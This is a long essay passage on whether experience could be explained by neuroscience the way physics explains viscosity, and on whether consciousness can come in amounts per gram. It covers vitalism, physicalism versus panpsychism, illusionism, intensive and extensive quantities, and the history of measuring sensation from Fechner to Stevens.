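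According to Garrett (2006), in *What the History of Vitalism Teaches Us About Consciousness*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the same history against Chalmers, claiming that if Chalmers's argument about consciousness worked, a parallel argument would prove vitalism. A vitalist could accept every explanation of growth, healing and reproduction and still insist that nobody had explained life itself. Patricia Churchland, a philosopher who works closely with neuroscientists, drew the more general lesson that whether a problem seems mysterious depends on us and how much we currently know, so the mystery tells us little about whether anyone can solve it.

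Chalmers replies that vitalists had a different kind of doubt. They couldn't see how a mechanism could do what living things do, such as grow a body from an egg, and biologists answered them by finding mechanisms that do it. People puzzled by experience can grant that mechanisms in the brain do everything a brain does and still be puzzled.

Whether this is true of the vitalists is a question for historians. In *Might Overcoming the Explanatory Gap Be Like Overcoming Vitalism?*, LaPorte (2008) finds that "vitalism" covered several claims, including that only living tissue can make organic chemicals. In 1828 Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a substance found in urine, without using a living body. Vitalism survived this, although textbooks often say otherwise. The chemist Jöns Jakob Berzelius replied that urea must not be a proper organic compound. Wöhler had also obtained one of his ingredients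 from animal horn, so perhaps life was still needed somewhere. In 1845 Hermann Kolbe made acetic acid from entirely inorganic materials. Vitalists gradually retreated to narrower claims, such as Louis Pasteur's view that fermentation requires living organisms, which also turned out to be wrong.

Another claim was about how embryos develop. Wilhelm Roux killed one of the two cells of a divided frog egg, and the other grew into half an embryo, as one might expect from a machine that has lost half its parts. In 1891 Hans Driesch separated the two cells of a sea urchin embryo, and each grew into a whole animal. Driesch concluded that something non-mechanical was guiding the embryos' development.

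All of these were claims about what mechanisms can do, so experiments and better knowledge of mechanisms could prove them wrong. But LaPorte points out that some vitalists also argued from sensation and consciousness, and were still doing so in 1939. Biologists stopped discussing that argument without ever answering it, but philosophers still discuss it. LaPorte therefore thinks the defeat of vitalism is no precedent for solving the problem of experience, since this part of vitalism was that problem and nobody has solved it.

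Garrett disagrees, and argues that the comparison has some merit. He had earlier written about the botanist Nehemiah Grew in *Vitalism and teleology in the natural philosophy of Nehemiah Grew (1641–1712)* (2003). In a 1701 book, Grew argued that connecting an ear to nerves, and the nerves to a brain, only adds body to body, and that no amount of this can bring about life. Grew thought that no arrangement of matter could ever be enough, which is very close to what people now say about neurons and experience.

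So at least one vitalist doesn't fit Chalmers's description. But Grew's example was an ear, and he may have been thinking about the experience of hearing as well as what keeps an animal alive. Insofar as he meant biological life, he was wrong, and his mistake should make us a little less sure of similar arguments about experience. It doesn't show how to explain experience, though. Biologists could explain life because growth, reproduction and the rest are things that organisms do.

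The neuroscientist Anil Seth expects consciousness to turn out more like life than like temperature. Physicists found that temperature is a single quantity they could measure on one scale, but biologists never found a single quantity of life. They explained metabolism, development and reproduction separately, and the question of what life really is came to seem less urgent. Seth hopes to explain particular features of experience one by one, such as why seeing a room feels different from feeling anxious, largely in terms of how the brain predicts the signals it receives. If he is right, consciousness could be fully explicable without being measurable on a single scale.

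The philosopher Philip Goff answers Seth in *Putting Consciousness First*, a set of replies to critics of his book *Galileo's Error*. He argues that the facts biologists had to explain were public, since anyone with a microscope can watch a cell divide, whereas nobody can look into another person's head and see an experience. Goff also complains that Seth begins with how an experience feels and then switches to what the brain predicts, which is easier to explain. Seth thinks that critics like Goff demand too much, because a good scientific explanation needn't be intuitively satisfying. Goff replies that he wants an explanation from which the quality of the experience follows, as liquidity follows from facts about molecules, whether or not it feels satisfying.

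Goff also argues that physical science has done so well since Galileo because Galileo told scientists to concentrate on what they could measure and to leave out colours, tastes and smells. This weakens the argument that science will explain experience because it has explained everything else. But Goff needs his other arguments to show that scientists can't bring those qualities back in.

### Carroll's argument from physics

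The physicist Sean Carroll argues in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics* that the laws of physics leave no room for an extra ingredient in the brain. The Core Theory, as he calls it, combines the quantum field theory that describes the brain's particles with the physics of weak gravity. It doesn't cover dark matter or the Big Bang, but he thinks it covers everything that happens in the brain.

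Experiments have confirmed the theory for collisions in which particles exchange up to about 100 billion electron volts of energy. The chemical reactions in a living body involve less than 100 electron volts. Physicists could be wrong that the theory applies to the brain only if they had overestimated its range by a factor of more than a billion.

Carroll argues that the laws of physics don't change when a great many particles come together in a complicated arrangement such as a brain. By the standards of particle physics, a brain is practically empty. If it were divided into cubes about two trillionths of a metre wide, a natural length for an electron, there would be about 10³² cubes and only 10²⁷ particles, or fewer than one particle for every 100,000 cubes. Also, in the Core Theory a field at one point responds only to the fields at that same point, so an electron behaves the same way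 in a brain as in a rock if the fields around it are the same.

An added mental ingredient might change how particles move, for example by slightly altering the charge of electrons in a conscious brain. Carroll doesn't claim to rule this out, but he wants to see the equations, including what happens to the conservation of energy. Even giving electrons an extra mental state, so that each could be either happy or sad, would change the measured rates at which they scatter off other particles, because those rates depend on how many possible states an electron has.

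If the ingredient doesn't affect how anything moves, it plays no part in why people cry at funerals or argue about consciousness. Carroll thinks such an ingredient isn't what most people mean by consciousness.

He concludes that consciousness is weakly emergent. We can describe the same person in terms of neurons or in terms of experiences, and the two descriptions match up. In *Big Picture Part Five*, a post about one of his books, he writes that this should surprise us no more than the emergence of temperature and pressure. He also imagines a debate with someone who believes in separate mental properties, which ends with his opponent repeating that atoms without feelings will never add up to something that feels, and him repeating that they will.

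The comparison with temperature is weaker than the rest of the argument. Physicists can say exactly how the temperature of a gas depends on the speeds of its particles, and why a thermometer reads what it does. Carroll believes that a similar rule connects brain states to experiences, but he admits that nobody can state it. In another post, *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)*, he says that he has no good ideas about how consciousness works. He gives a reason to expect an explanation in terms of known physics, which is that the alternatives look bad, but he doesn't have that explanation, whereas physicists do have one for the viscosity of helium.

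### Goff's answer to Carroll

Goff is one of the panpsychists who think that the intrinsic natures of physical things are forms of experience, and he says Carroll has misunderstood what this adds to physics. In Goff's view, an electron's charge is itself a form of consciousness, rather than a property the electron has alongside a little consciousness. Everything physicists describe is then something consciousness does, so consciousness has plenty of effects without any change to the equations.

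Carroll responds by comparing two coffee cups, one on a wooden table and one on an iron table. The iron holds up its cup, but it would be silly to say that iron explains why cups don't fall, since wood works just as well. Similarly, a world made of consciousness and a world made of ordinary matter would contain the same movements. Consciousness can't explain a difference in behaviour between the two worlds, because there isn't one.

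This is a good argument against using panpsychism to explain behaviour. But Goff mainly wants to explain why there is experience, and he would say that Carroll has left this out by counting only behaviour as something to explain. Goff acknowledges that his own view still faces a serious problem, because he has to explain how the tiny experiences of particles combine into the experience of a person.

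Goff also defends a bolder possibility, in which a whole brain has strongly emergent powers. He says this would not modify the Core Theory, which would still be a complete account of what particles do by themselves. The brain as a whole would add its own influence on them. But he accepts that a being who knew everything about the particles and relied only on the Core Theory would sometimes wrongly predict where they would go. Carroll takes the Core Theory to predict where particles actually go, so he seems right that the theory would be false if Goff's possibility were true.

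Goff thinks we know too little about the brain to rule out such powers. When he wrote in 2021, researchers hadn't finished mapping the connections in a maggot's brain. They have since mapped the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons, but a map of connections doesn't show whether every particle moves as physicists predict. Carroll is confident because the theory has succeeded elsewhere and would be hard to change only inside brains.

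Goff and Carroll also discuss zombies. Carroll notes that in a zombie world, a zombie Goff writes the same book and a zombie Carroll writes the same reply. He also reverses the usual argument by reasoning that if we can conceive of experience being entirely physical, and whatever we can conceive of is possible, then a physical duplicate of a conscious person would have to be conscious, and zombies are impossible. He doesn't expect this to convert anyone. People find zombies conceivable if they already find it inconceivable that experience is physical, so each argument appeals mainly to those who accept its conclusion.

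Like defenders of the phenomenal-concept strategy, he adds that a zombie would insist that it has experiences as sincerely as we do, so our claims to have them are no evidence of anything non-physical.

### Explaining why people think they are conscious

Carroll's point about what zombies say suggests another approach, which is to explain why people think consciousness is so hard to explain. Chalmers called this the "meta-problem of consciousness" in 2018. Saying that consciousness is hard to explain is a behaviour, and presumably a mechanism in the brain produces it. Neuroscientists could therefore look for that mechanism without first deciding what experience is.

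Chalmers had earlier sketched how part of such an explanation might work for colour. To tell a ripe tomato from a leaf, the visual system compares signals from cells that respond to different wavelengths. The parts of the brain that control speech receive something like a finished label, different for the tomato and the leaf, without the details of the comparison. If we ask a system built like this how it tells the two colours apart, it can't describe the comparison. It can only report that one looks red and the other green, and that it can't say anything more about what red is like, and it would report this indescribable quality whether or not it had one.

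Illusionists think a complete explanation of this kind would leave nothing else to explain. Keith Frankish, who gave the view its name in 2016, compares consciousness to an apparent case of moving objects with the mind. We could rewrite physics to allow for such a power, try to explain it with the physics we have, or suspect that nobody has it and look for what makes it seem as if they do. Frankish takes the third approach to experience. People do see, remember and suffer, he says, but their brains misrepresent these states as having private, indescribable qualities.

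On this view, a version of the fluid analogy works, because what needs explaining is a judgement people make about themselves, and judging is something brains do. A derivation from neurons would have to end in this judgement, just as a derivation of viscosity ends in a relation between stress and the motion of a fluid. It would not have to explain a quality that can't be described by what it does.

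The obvious objection is that an illusion is itself an experience. When a stage magician makes a woman seem to float, she really does look to the audience as if she is floating. Pain seems to leave even less room for error because, as Kripke pointed out, anything that feels exactly like pain is pain. Searle pressed this objection against Dennett, who held a similar view.

Illusionists reply that "seems" has two meanings. It can mean that a person has a certain experience, or only that something in her brain leads her to judge that things are a certain way. Illusionists need only the second, and a person can apparently make such a judgment without having the experience. People with a rare condition called Anton's syndrome have gone blind from brain damage, but they insist that they can see and may confidently describe a room they are not seeing. They sincerely believe that they are having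 a visual experience, but they are apparently mistaken.

Even so, being wrong about whether one is seeing a room is different from being wrong about whether anything has ever hurt. Most people who stub a toe are surer that it hurts than of any theory about why they think so. An illusionist can reply that a convincing illusion would work this way, and that the strength of the conviction is one more thing to explain. This reply is consistent, but it means that introspection could never count against illusionism, which makes the view hard to believe as well as hard to argue with.

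Goff sees no stable position between Dennett and Chalmers. He thinks that either some facts about experience go beyond what anyone can publicly observe, or a science of consciousness has only behaviour and brain activity to explain. Materialists such as Papineau and Levine would disagree, since they accept that experience is real and think it is physical, but don't claim to deduce it from physical facts. But Goff's choice does apply to anyone who wants to derive experience the way physicists derive viscosity. They have to either define experience by what it does or explain how a derivation could end in something they can't define that way.

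Chalmers is not an illusionist, but he has said that he would be one if he were a materialist. He thinks experience is something more than the brain mechanism that makes us say we are conscious. But if that mechanism would make us say so whether or not we were conscious, it seems to be a lucky coincidence that we are right.

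## Intensive and extensive quantities, and what "per gram" requires

The arguments so far have been about whether facts about neurons could explain experience. Whether experience has an amount per gram is a separate question, and to answer it we need to know when it makes sense to divide something by mass.

Physicists and chemists classify quantities by whether they double when two identical samples are combined. Redlich (1969), in *Intensive and Extensive Properties*, quotes a definition from a 1923 textbook by the chemists Gilbert Lewis and Merle Randall, who imagined two one-kilogram brass weights or two identical balloons of hydrogen. Two balloons have double the mass, volume and energy of one, so these quantities are extensive. Temperature, pressure and density stay the same, so they are intensive.

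In symbols, let S be a sample and kS a sample k times as large, of the same material in the same condition. Then a quantity X is

extensive if X(kS) = k × X(S)

intensive if X(kS) = X(S)

The definition covers dividing a sample as well as adding to it, because k can be less than one. Half a litre of water has half the mass of a litre but the same temperature.

The ratio of two extensive quantities doesn't depend on the size of the sample. A sample k times as large has k times the energy and k times the mass, so k cancels and the energy per gram stays the same. Chemists call a quantity divided by mass "specific". IUPAC's *specific* (1997), an entry in a standard dictionary of chemical terms, gives the example of specific volume, which is volume divided by mass.

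A later entry, IUPAC's *extensive quantity* (2025), defines extensive quantities as those that add up over the parts of a system. Touchette, in *When is a quantity additive, and when is it extensive?*, warns that physicists often fail to distinguish adding up from growing in proportion to size. When two half-kilogram drops of water merge aboard a space station, the new drop has less surface area than the two had together, and so slightly less surface energy. The difference is under a thousandth of a joule, enough to warm the water by about a fifth of a millionth of a degree. For samples we can see and handle, this discrepancy is small enough to ignore when adding up the energy of water.

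### Where the terms came from

The German physicist Georg Helm used similar words in 1898 for a different distinction. Work is often the product of two factors, such as pressure and a change in volume, or voltage and the charge that flows. Helm called pressure and voltage "intensities" and volume and charge "extensities". According to Redlich, Richard Tolman introduced "extensive" and "intensive" in the modern sense in 1917, evidently without knowing about Helm, and scientists have confused the two distinctions ever since.

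Helm's extensities are easy to confuse with quantities that double when the system doubles, because most of them do double. Redlich's counterexample is a pair of identical batteries. They supply twice the charge of one battery at the same voltage when connected side by side, but the same charge at twice the voltage when connected end to end. Whether voltage is extensive therefore depends on how one connects the batteries. This problem hardly arises with jars of honey, because there is only one obvious way to combine them.

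Philosophers had used the same pair of words much earlier. Kant called a magnitude extensive when "the representation of the parts makes possible the representation of the whole", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*. A line is extensive because we can picture it only by running through its parts one after another. Warmth and colour are intensive for Kant because we take in their strength all at once and imagine weaker degrees by letting them fade towards nothing.

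Kant sorted magnitudes by how the mind grasps them, so his classification can differ from a physicist's. For example, electrical resistance adds up when we connect resistors end to end, but we don't build up our idea of it from parts in space or time. As Mattey explains in *Anticipations of Perception*, Kant also thought that whatever we sense has an intensive magnitude, so any red, however faint, could be fainter. On this view, a sensation can be stronger or weaker without being made of smaller sensations.

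### Joules per gram and viscosity per gram

Melting ice at 0 °C takes about 334 joules per gram. A 20-gram ice cube needs about 6,700 joules and a one-tonne block needs about 334 million, but the heat per gram is the same for both. It is a property of ice, so someone who has measured it with an ice cube can calculate the heat needed to melt an iceberg.

Totals are useful too, for different purposes. In Redlich's example, someone designing a chemical plant wants to know how many kilograms of mercury to buy, but judges the product by how many grams of salt it contains per kilogram.

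Viscosity, by contrast, does not depend on how much water there is. IAPWS (2008), an international association that sets reference values for water and steam, publishes a formula for the viscosity of water whose only inputs are temperature and density. At 25 °C and ordinary pressure, it gives about 0.89 mPa·s for either a gram or a kilogram. Dividing by mass gives 0.89 mPa·s per gram for the gram of water and 0.00089 mPa·s per gram for the kilogram. The second number is a thousand times smaller only because there is a thousand times as much water. To get the viscosity back from either number, we would have to multiply by the mass again.

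(Physicists do divide viscosity by density, which gives the ν in the Navier–Stokes equations. This works because density is intensive too, so ν doesn't depend on how much fluid there is.)

An amount per gram can make sense without describing a material. A balloon rubbed on a jumper has a certain electric charge per gram, but that figure depends more on how the balloon was rubbed than on what it is made of. And if an object isn't uniform, dividing an amount by the object's mass gives only an average. In a fruit cake, for example, a gram of walnut has nearly twice as many calories as a gram of the cake around it.

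### A quantity that is neither kind

Some quantities are neither extensive nor intensive. Redlich mentions the square root of a sample's volume, which grows by about 41% when the sample doubles. That quantity has little practical use, but gravity provides a more natural example.

The gravitational binding energy of a planet is the energy needed to pull all its matter apart against its own gravity. To calculate it, we can imagine building the planet in thin layers and adding up the energy released as each layer falls into place. Suppose the planet so far has mass m and radius r. A layer of mass dm that falls from far away releases an energy of

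G m dm / r

where G is the gravitational constant. If the density ρ is the same throughout, r grows as the cube root of m, so the energy released per gram of new material grows as m^(2/3). Adding up all the layers until the mass reaches M gives

binding energy = (3/5) G (4πρ/3)^(1/3) M^(5/3)

Doubling the mass at the same density therefore multiplies the binding energy by 2^(5/3), or about 3.2, and the binding energy per gram by about 1.6. If the Earth were uniform, its binding energy would be about 37,000 joules per gram, roughly what burning a gram of fat releases. For a one-kilogram ball with the same density as the Earth, it is about a trillionth of a joule per gram. Binding energy per gram depends on the size of the whole body, so it is not a property of the rock itself.

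The binding energy grows so fast because every gram attracts every other gram. Doubling the number of grams makes four times as many pairs, but the grams in each pair are on average about 1.26 times as far apart, so the binding energy grows by a factor of 4/1.26, or about 3.2. Water molecules noticeably attract only their near neighbours, so doubling the amount of water only about doubles the number of attracting pairs. *Nonadditive entropy and nonextensive statistical mechanics* (2009) states in a footnote that total energy is extensive when forces are short-range but not when they are long-range.

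Here too, the answer depends on how the objects are combined. Two identical planets far apart have twice the binding energy of one, and the total rises above that only when they merge.

The table shows what happens when the mass of a body doubles while its density stays the same.

| Quantity | Total is multiplied by | Amount per gram is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Viscosity of a liquid | 1 | 0.5 |
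| Surface area of a sphere | 1.59 | 0.79 |
| Heat needed to melt a block of ice | 2 | 1 |
| Gravitational binding energy of a sphere | 3.17 | 1.59 |

Only the heat needed for melting has an amount per gram that doesn't depend on the size of the body.

### Flesh, faces and clocks

Many properties depend on how an object is organised, and half the object may not have them at all. If we cut a pendulum clock in two, neither half keeps time. Half a sample would have half the amount of an extensive quantity and the same value of an intensive one. A clock's rate is therefore neither extensive nor intensive, even though two identical clocks side by side run at the same rate as one.

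Similarly, half a laptop does not run half a program. A data centre may keep a website running after losing half its machines, but only because engineers designed it so that the remaining machines could do the whole job. How much still works after a cut depends on how the system is organised and where it is cut, so the mass of each piece isn't enough to predict it.

Aristotle, in *The History of Animals*, drew a similar distinction between parts of the body. Flesh divides into flesh, but a hand does not divide into hands, or a face into faces. A hand is made of flesh, sinews and bones, each of which divides into more of the same. We can measure out half a kilo of flesh, but not half a kilo of face in the same sense, since a large enough piece of a face is just flesh and bone.

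Aristotle thought that abilities such as walking belonged to parts like feet, but he placed the sense of touch in flesh or something similarly uniform. We now know that feeling a touch normally depends on nerves connected to a brain, so flesh alone is not enough. Flesh isn't uniform at every scale either, because it consists of cells, and a piece of a cell is not flesh. But the energy content per gram of muscle is still well defined, because a gram contains so many cells.

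### When a whole is just the sum of its parts

Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, gives a stricter test than doubling. He calls a property aggregative if it depends on the parts but not on how they are organised, and he sets four conditions:

1. Rearranging the parts, or swapping them for similar ones, leaves the property unchanged.
2. Adding or removing parts changes at most the amount of the property.
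3. Taking the whole apart and regrouping the parts leaves the property unchanged.
4. The parts don't help or hinder one another in producing the property.

The mass of a heap of sand passes all four. We can stir the heap, add a bucketful, or divide it into piles and sweep them together again, and the total is always the sum of the masses of the grains. This is less common than one might expect. In Wimsatt's table of examples, mass is the only truly aggregative property, and he says that the other known ones are also conserved physical quantities, such as net charge. (Even mass needs some care. A helium nucleus has about 0.7% less mass than the separate protons and neutrons that make it up, so strictly one has to count mass and energy together.)

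Volume fails the fourth condition. Fifty-eight grams of dry table salt take up about 27 cubic centimetres, but dissolving them in a litre of water adds only about 18. Wimsatt says that salt water takes up less room than the water alone. This is true of some salts, such as magnesium sulphate in small amounts, but not of table salt.

Whether viscosity passes depends on what we count as the parts. If they are spoonfuls of water at the same temperature, we can stir them, add more, or pour them into cups and back, and the viscosity stays the same. But at 20 °C, water has a viscosity of about 1 mPa·s and glycerol, a syrupy liquid, about 1,400, while a mixture of equal weights of the two has about 6, far below the average of 700. This is because each kind of molecule changes how easily the other can move. If the parts are single molecules, viscosity fails, because one molecule has no viscosity and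 the same molecules arranged as ice don't flow like water.

A clock fails every condition. It stops if we swap the pendulum with a gear wheel, and adding another gear wheel doesn't make it keep more time. Its parts don't keep time when they're loose in a box. In a working clock, the pendulum controls when the wheels can turn, and the wheels give the pendulum small pushes that keep it swinging.

Wimsatt calls a property emergent if it fails at least one of the conditions. This sense is much weaker than Broad's, and many properties that are emergent in this sense have complete explanations. Wimsatt's example is an electronic oscillator made of a coil, a capacitor and a resistor connected in a loop with a voltage source. None of these parts oscillates alone, but engineers can calculate the circuit's frequency from their properties. With little resistance, it is close to 1/(2π√(LC)), where L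 is the coil's opposition to changes in current and C is the charge the capacitor stores per volt. A coil of one millihenry and a capacitor of one microfarad give about 5,000 oscillations per second. The parts fully explain the circuit's frequency, just as they explain its mass, even though only the mass is a sum over the parts.

### Four conditions for an amount per gram

For "X per gram" to say how much X there is in a material, X has to meet four conditions:

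1. X comes in degrees.
2. The degrees have a true zero and a unit.
3. X adds up over parts.
4. The thing that has X is a quantity of material.

Mass and temperature come in degrees, but some properties do not. *Metaphysics of Quantity and the Limit of Phenomenal Concepts* gives the example of being prime, since a number is either prime or not. A train ticket is also either valid or not, so there is no such thing as its validity per gram.

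Without a true zero, the choice of scale can change which sample has more per gram. Suppose one gram of water is at 10 °C and two grams are at 30 °C. The smaller sample has 10 degrees per gram and the larger one has 15. In Fahrenheit the temperatures are 50 and 86 degrees, so the order reverses, with 50 degrees per gram for the smaller sample and 43 for the larger. Dividing a mineral's hardness on the Mohs scale by its mass would be meaningless. The scale has no unit and ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which can scratch which, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that equal steps on it don't stand for equal differences in hardness.

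Temperature in kelvins has a true zero and a unit, but it isn't additive. Combining two cups of tea at 350 kelvins gives tea at 350 kelvins, not 700. Gravitational binding energy isn't additive either. Two separate planets of equal mass together have only about 63% of the binding energy of the planet they would form by merging.

Whether a quantity adds up can depend on how we measure it. If two amplifiers in series each make a signal ten times as strong, together they make it a hundred times as strong, so their gains multiply. Sound engineers measure gain in decibels partly because decibels add. We could make binding energy extensive by raising it to the power 3/5, but the result would no longer be an energy that we could add to other energies. Viscosity can't be made extensive in this way. A litre of water has the same viscosity as two litres, so the square, the logarithm or anything else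 we calculate from the viscosity is also the same for both.

A quantity can meet the first three conditions and still not belong to a material. For example, a town can cast no votes or ten thousand, and the votes from its districts add up to the total. We could divide that total by the combined weight of the voters, but the result would mostly reflect how heavy the voters were. Each vote belongs to a whole person, not to the grams that make up that person, so someone who gains ten kilograms doesn't get more votes.

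Viscosity comes in degrees, has a true zero and a unit, and belongs to a quantity of fluid. The only requirement for a "per gram" measure that it fails is adding up over parts, yet it can be explained by molecules. The theory that precisely predicts helium's viscosity also implies that helium in a large flask is no more viscous than helium in a small one. If experience didn't add up over the parts of a brain, that alone wouldn't be a reason to think neurons couldn't explain it.

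## Whether experience comes in amounts

For experience to have an amount per gram, it would have to come in degrees, with a true zero and a unit. People talk as if it comes in degrees, but they use "more conscious" to mean several different things. A sensation can be more intense, as when a toothache gets worse. An experience can be richer, as when someone steps out of an empty corridor into a street market. And people who say that a human being is more conscious than an ant seem to mean that the human is conscious to a higher degree.

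The intensity of an experience and its richness don't have to go together. Someone in a dark, quiet room with a terrible toothache has an intense experience that is poor in most other ways. Someone gazing at a forest has a rich experience with nothing intense in it. It is hard to say which of them is more conscious overall, or whether that question makes sense.

People have been trying to measure intensity for longer than the other two. In 1860 Gustav Fechner, a physicist turned philosopher, thought he had found its zero point and its unit.

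### Fechner's unit of sensation

Someone holding a one-pound weight notices an added pound, but someone carrying a hundredweight doesn't. The physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber found that the smallest increase people notice is roughly a fixed fraction of what is already there. For weights lifted one after the other with the same hand, he put the fraction at 1/40. A person who can just tell 410 grams from 400 should therefore need an extra 100 grams to notice a change from 4,000.

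Weber's law is about what people notice. Fechner used it to build a scale for the sensations themselves, by taking the smallest noticeable increase as his unit. William James explains the construction in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), in a chapter that the website Classics in the History of Psychology reproduces. Let A be a stimulus just too weak to feel, and let r be the fraction by which a stimulus has to grow before anyone notices. The sensation is then 0 at A, 1 at A(1 + r), 2 at A(1 + r)², and so on. For a stimulus of strength R, the number of steps is

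S = log(R/A) / log(1 + r)

If we measure R in multiples of A, this is Fechner's law:

S = C log R

where C is a constant that differs from one sense to another.

For light of medium brightness, people notice an increase of 1 to 2 percent. If the figure were 2 percent at every brightness, doubling the strength of any light would add 35 units of sensation. A light 100 times as strong as the weakest visible one would produce about 233 units, and a light 10,000 times as strong would produce about 465, so the second would look exactly twice as bright as the first. Fechner's scale has a unit and a zero, where sensation stops, so it would meet both conditions if it measured what he thought it did.

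Weber's law is only approximate. In one laboratory, the smallest noticeable increase in a lifted weight was 1/21 of the weight at 250 grams, 1/114 at 2,500 grams and 1/98 at 2,750. James's more basic objection was that Fechner simply assumed that all barely noticeable steps in sensation are the same size. A small addition to a weak sensation might be as noticeable as a large addition to a strong one. Sensation could then grow in direct proportion to the stimulus, and the brighter of the two lights would look 100 times as bright as the dimmer one instead of twice as bright. Both accounts fit Weber's law, so data about what people notice can't show which is right.

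Experimenters also asked people to judge their sensations directly. The Belgian scientist Joseph Delboeuf showed observers three rings in different shades of grey and adjusted one until the middle shade seemed equally far from the other two. Under Fechner's law, the light that looks halfway between intensities of 1 and 100 should have an intensity of 10. If sensation were directly proportional to intensity, it would be about 50. Delboeuf's results agreed with Fechner. Later experimenters found that the contrast between neighbouring shades badly distorted such judgements, and one of them, Julius Merkel, got midpoints far from both predictions but closer to direct proportion. James concluded that the psychological outcome of Fechner's work "is just nothing", and added that nobody had ever used the numbers to test a theory or discover anything.

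### Pink, scarlet and the prick of a pin

Other critics thought better experiments would not help, because a strong sensation isn't made of weaker ones. This is often called the quantity objection. A two-metre plank contains two one-metre lengths, and we can saw it in half to check. But James says that our feeling of pink is surely not a portion of our feeling of scarlet, and that the light of an electric arc doesn't seem to contain the light of a candle. The German physiologist Johannes von Kries argued in 1882 that nobody had said what it would mean for a step between two faint sensations to equal a step between two strong ones, and that calling them equal was therefore only a convention.

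The French philosopher Henri Bergson went further and denied, in *Time and Free Will*, that sensations have magnitudes at all. He argued that one thing can be greater than another only if it contains the other, as a larger number contains a smaller one, and that sensations don't contain each other. He asked readers to hold a pin in the right hand and prick the left hand more and more deeply. They would feel a tickle, then a touch, then a prick, then a pain at one point and finally a pain that spreads. In his view these are different sensations, and we call them a single growing sensation because we know that the right hand is pushing harder.

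Bergson gave a similar account of brightness. If four candles light a sheet of paper and someone puts one out, we say the white has become less bright. He thought we actually see a new shade, which differs from the old one much as one colour differs from another. We can place orange between red and yellow without thinking of it as a larger amount of either. Physicists don't measure sensations either when they compare lamps by eye. A lamp at twice the distance has to be four times as strong to make the paper look the same. The physicist only has to judge that the paper looks the same under both lamps, and never needs one sensation to be four times as great as another.

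This is too strong as an argument against degrees of any kind. Temperature and viscosity both come in degrees, even though water at 40 °C doesn't contain water at 20 °C as a part, and the viscosity of honey doesn't contain the viscosity of water. Bergson knew that philosophers such as Kant had allowed for magnitudes that don't consist of parts. He called this an evasion because he thought anything that can increase ought to increase by some amount. But physicists can say how much a temperature has increased without finding the smaller temperature inside the larger one.

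James drew a more moderate conclusion. He thought that when we say one light looks twice as bright as another, we mean that the stronger light seems about as far above the weaker one as the weaker one is above the bottom of the scale. The statement can then be meaningful without a sensation being made up of smaller ones. But it depends on how well people can judge such distances, which Merkel's and Delboeuf's experiments had left in doubt.

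Bergson is more persuasive about pain. He compares a worsening pain to a symphony in which more and more instruments join in, rather than to a single note that gets louder. As the pain grows, muscles tighten, the face contracts and breathing changes, and we feel all of this. If these added sensations were all that made a pain more intense, a more intense pain would be a richer experience, with more going on in it. They probably account for part of the intensity of a bad toothache. This explanation seems less plausible for a steady tone that someone turns up slightly, where no obvious new sensations are added.

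### The committee that could not agree

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee of physicists and psychologists to consider whether it is possible to measure human sensation. According to *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), one member complained in the 1938 interim report that his colleagues "came out by that same door as they went in". The committee worked for seven years without reaching agreement.

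For its final report in 1940, the committee concentrated on the sone scale, a scale of loudness that Stevens had helped to create. He and his colleagues had asked listeners to judge the ratio of loudness between two tones, for example by finding a tone half as loud as another. One of the 19 members argued that any law relating the strength of a sensation to the strength of its stimulus is "not merely false but is in fact meaningless" until somebody explains what it means to add sensations.

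The demand came from the way physicists measure length and weight. We can lay two rods end to end, or put two weights in the same pan of a balance, to find out by experiment what "one plus one" amounts to. Nobody could say which operation on two sensations of loudness would correspond to this. Playing both tones together doesn't work, because the listener then hears one new sound whose loudness is itself in question. Reese (1943), in *Norman Campbell's Theory of Fundamental Measurement*, describes the criticism as a "particularly vigorous attack" on the ideas behind psychologists' measurements.

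Stevens answered that addition is only one route to measurement. He claimed that with three suitable balances, one could make a complete set of standard weights without putting two of them in the same pan. He proposed to classify measurement scales by what one can find out about the things measured. Each scale in the table requires everything the scales above it require.

| Scale | What one must be able to establish | Example | What one can then say |
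|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Whether two things are the same | Numbers on football shirts | These are different players |
| Ordinal | Which of two things is greater | Hardness of minerals | This one is harder |
| Interval | Whether two differences are equal | Temperature in Celsius | It warmed up twice as much today as yesterday |
| Ratio | Whether two ratios are equal | Length, or temperature in kelvins | This one is twice as long |

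The type of scale depends on how its numbers can be changed without losing information. Converting lengths from metres to feet loses nothing, but if we added three to every length, a rod twice as long as another would no longer have twice the number. On an ordinal scale, only the order matters, so we could square a set of positive numbers and lose nothing. Many hospitals ask patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10. A patient whose rating falls from 8 to 4 is presumably in less pain, but the pain hasn't necessarily halved, because the patient might have rated the same two pains 9 and 6 if they had used the numbers a little differently.

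Statisticians later argued over Stevens's rules about which calculations suit which scale. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complain that people still apply these rules without addressing the original criticisms. But Stevens's reply to the committee doesn't depend on them. Temperatures in kelvins have meaningful ratios even though they don't add when we pour two cups of tea together, so the committee member was wrong to make addition a condition of all measurement.

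It is less certain that loudness has a ratio scale. In its modern form, the sone scale gives a value of 1 to a medium-pitched tone at 40 decibels and doubles the value with every further 10 decibels, so a tone at 80 decibels has a loudness of 16 sones. Under Fechner's law, every 10 decibels would instead add the same amount. Stevens required only that the rule for assigning numbers be consistent. But listeners told to find a tone "half as loud" will find one, perhaps consistently, even if there is no such ratio between their sensations. They may be relying on what they know about sounds, such as how much quieter a voice is from across a room. As James had said of Fechner's experiments, the experimenter records a judgement about the sensation.

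Physicists once had a similar difficulty with temperature. Mercury and alcohol don't expand at quite the same rate, so thermometers that used them disagreed, and nobody could say which was right. Physicists resolved this with a theory that connects temperature to heat and work. To show that 16 sones is really 16 times as much sensation as one sone, we would need a comparable theory of loudness.

Even with such a theory, a scale of loudness would not measure experience as a whole. Someone admiring a painting in a silent room is having an experience, though the loudness is zero. Nor does anyone know how to convert the intensity of a headache into sones, the unit of perceived loudness.

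### Levels and dimensions

Doctors often speak of levels of consciousness, with coma at the bottom, full alertness at the top, and drowsiness, sedation and states caused by brain injury in between. Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen argued in *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016) that this single scale is a mistake. They deny that we can rank people by how conscious they are, the way we can rank them by "age, height, or blood pressure".

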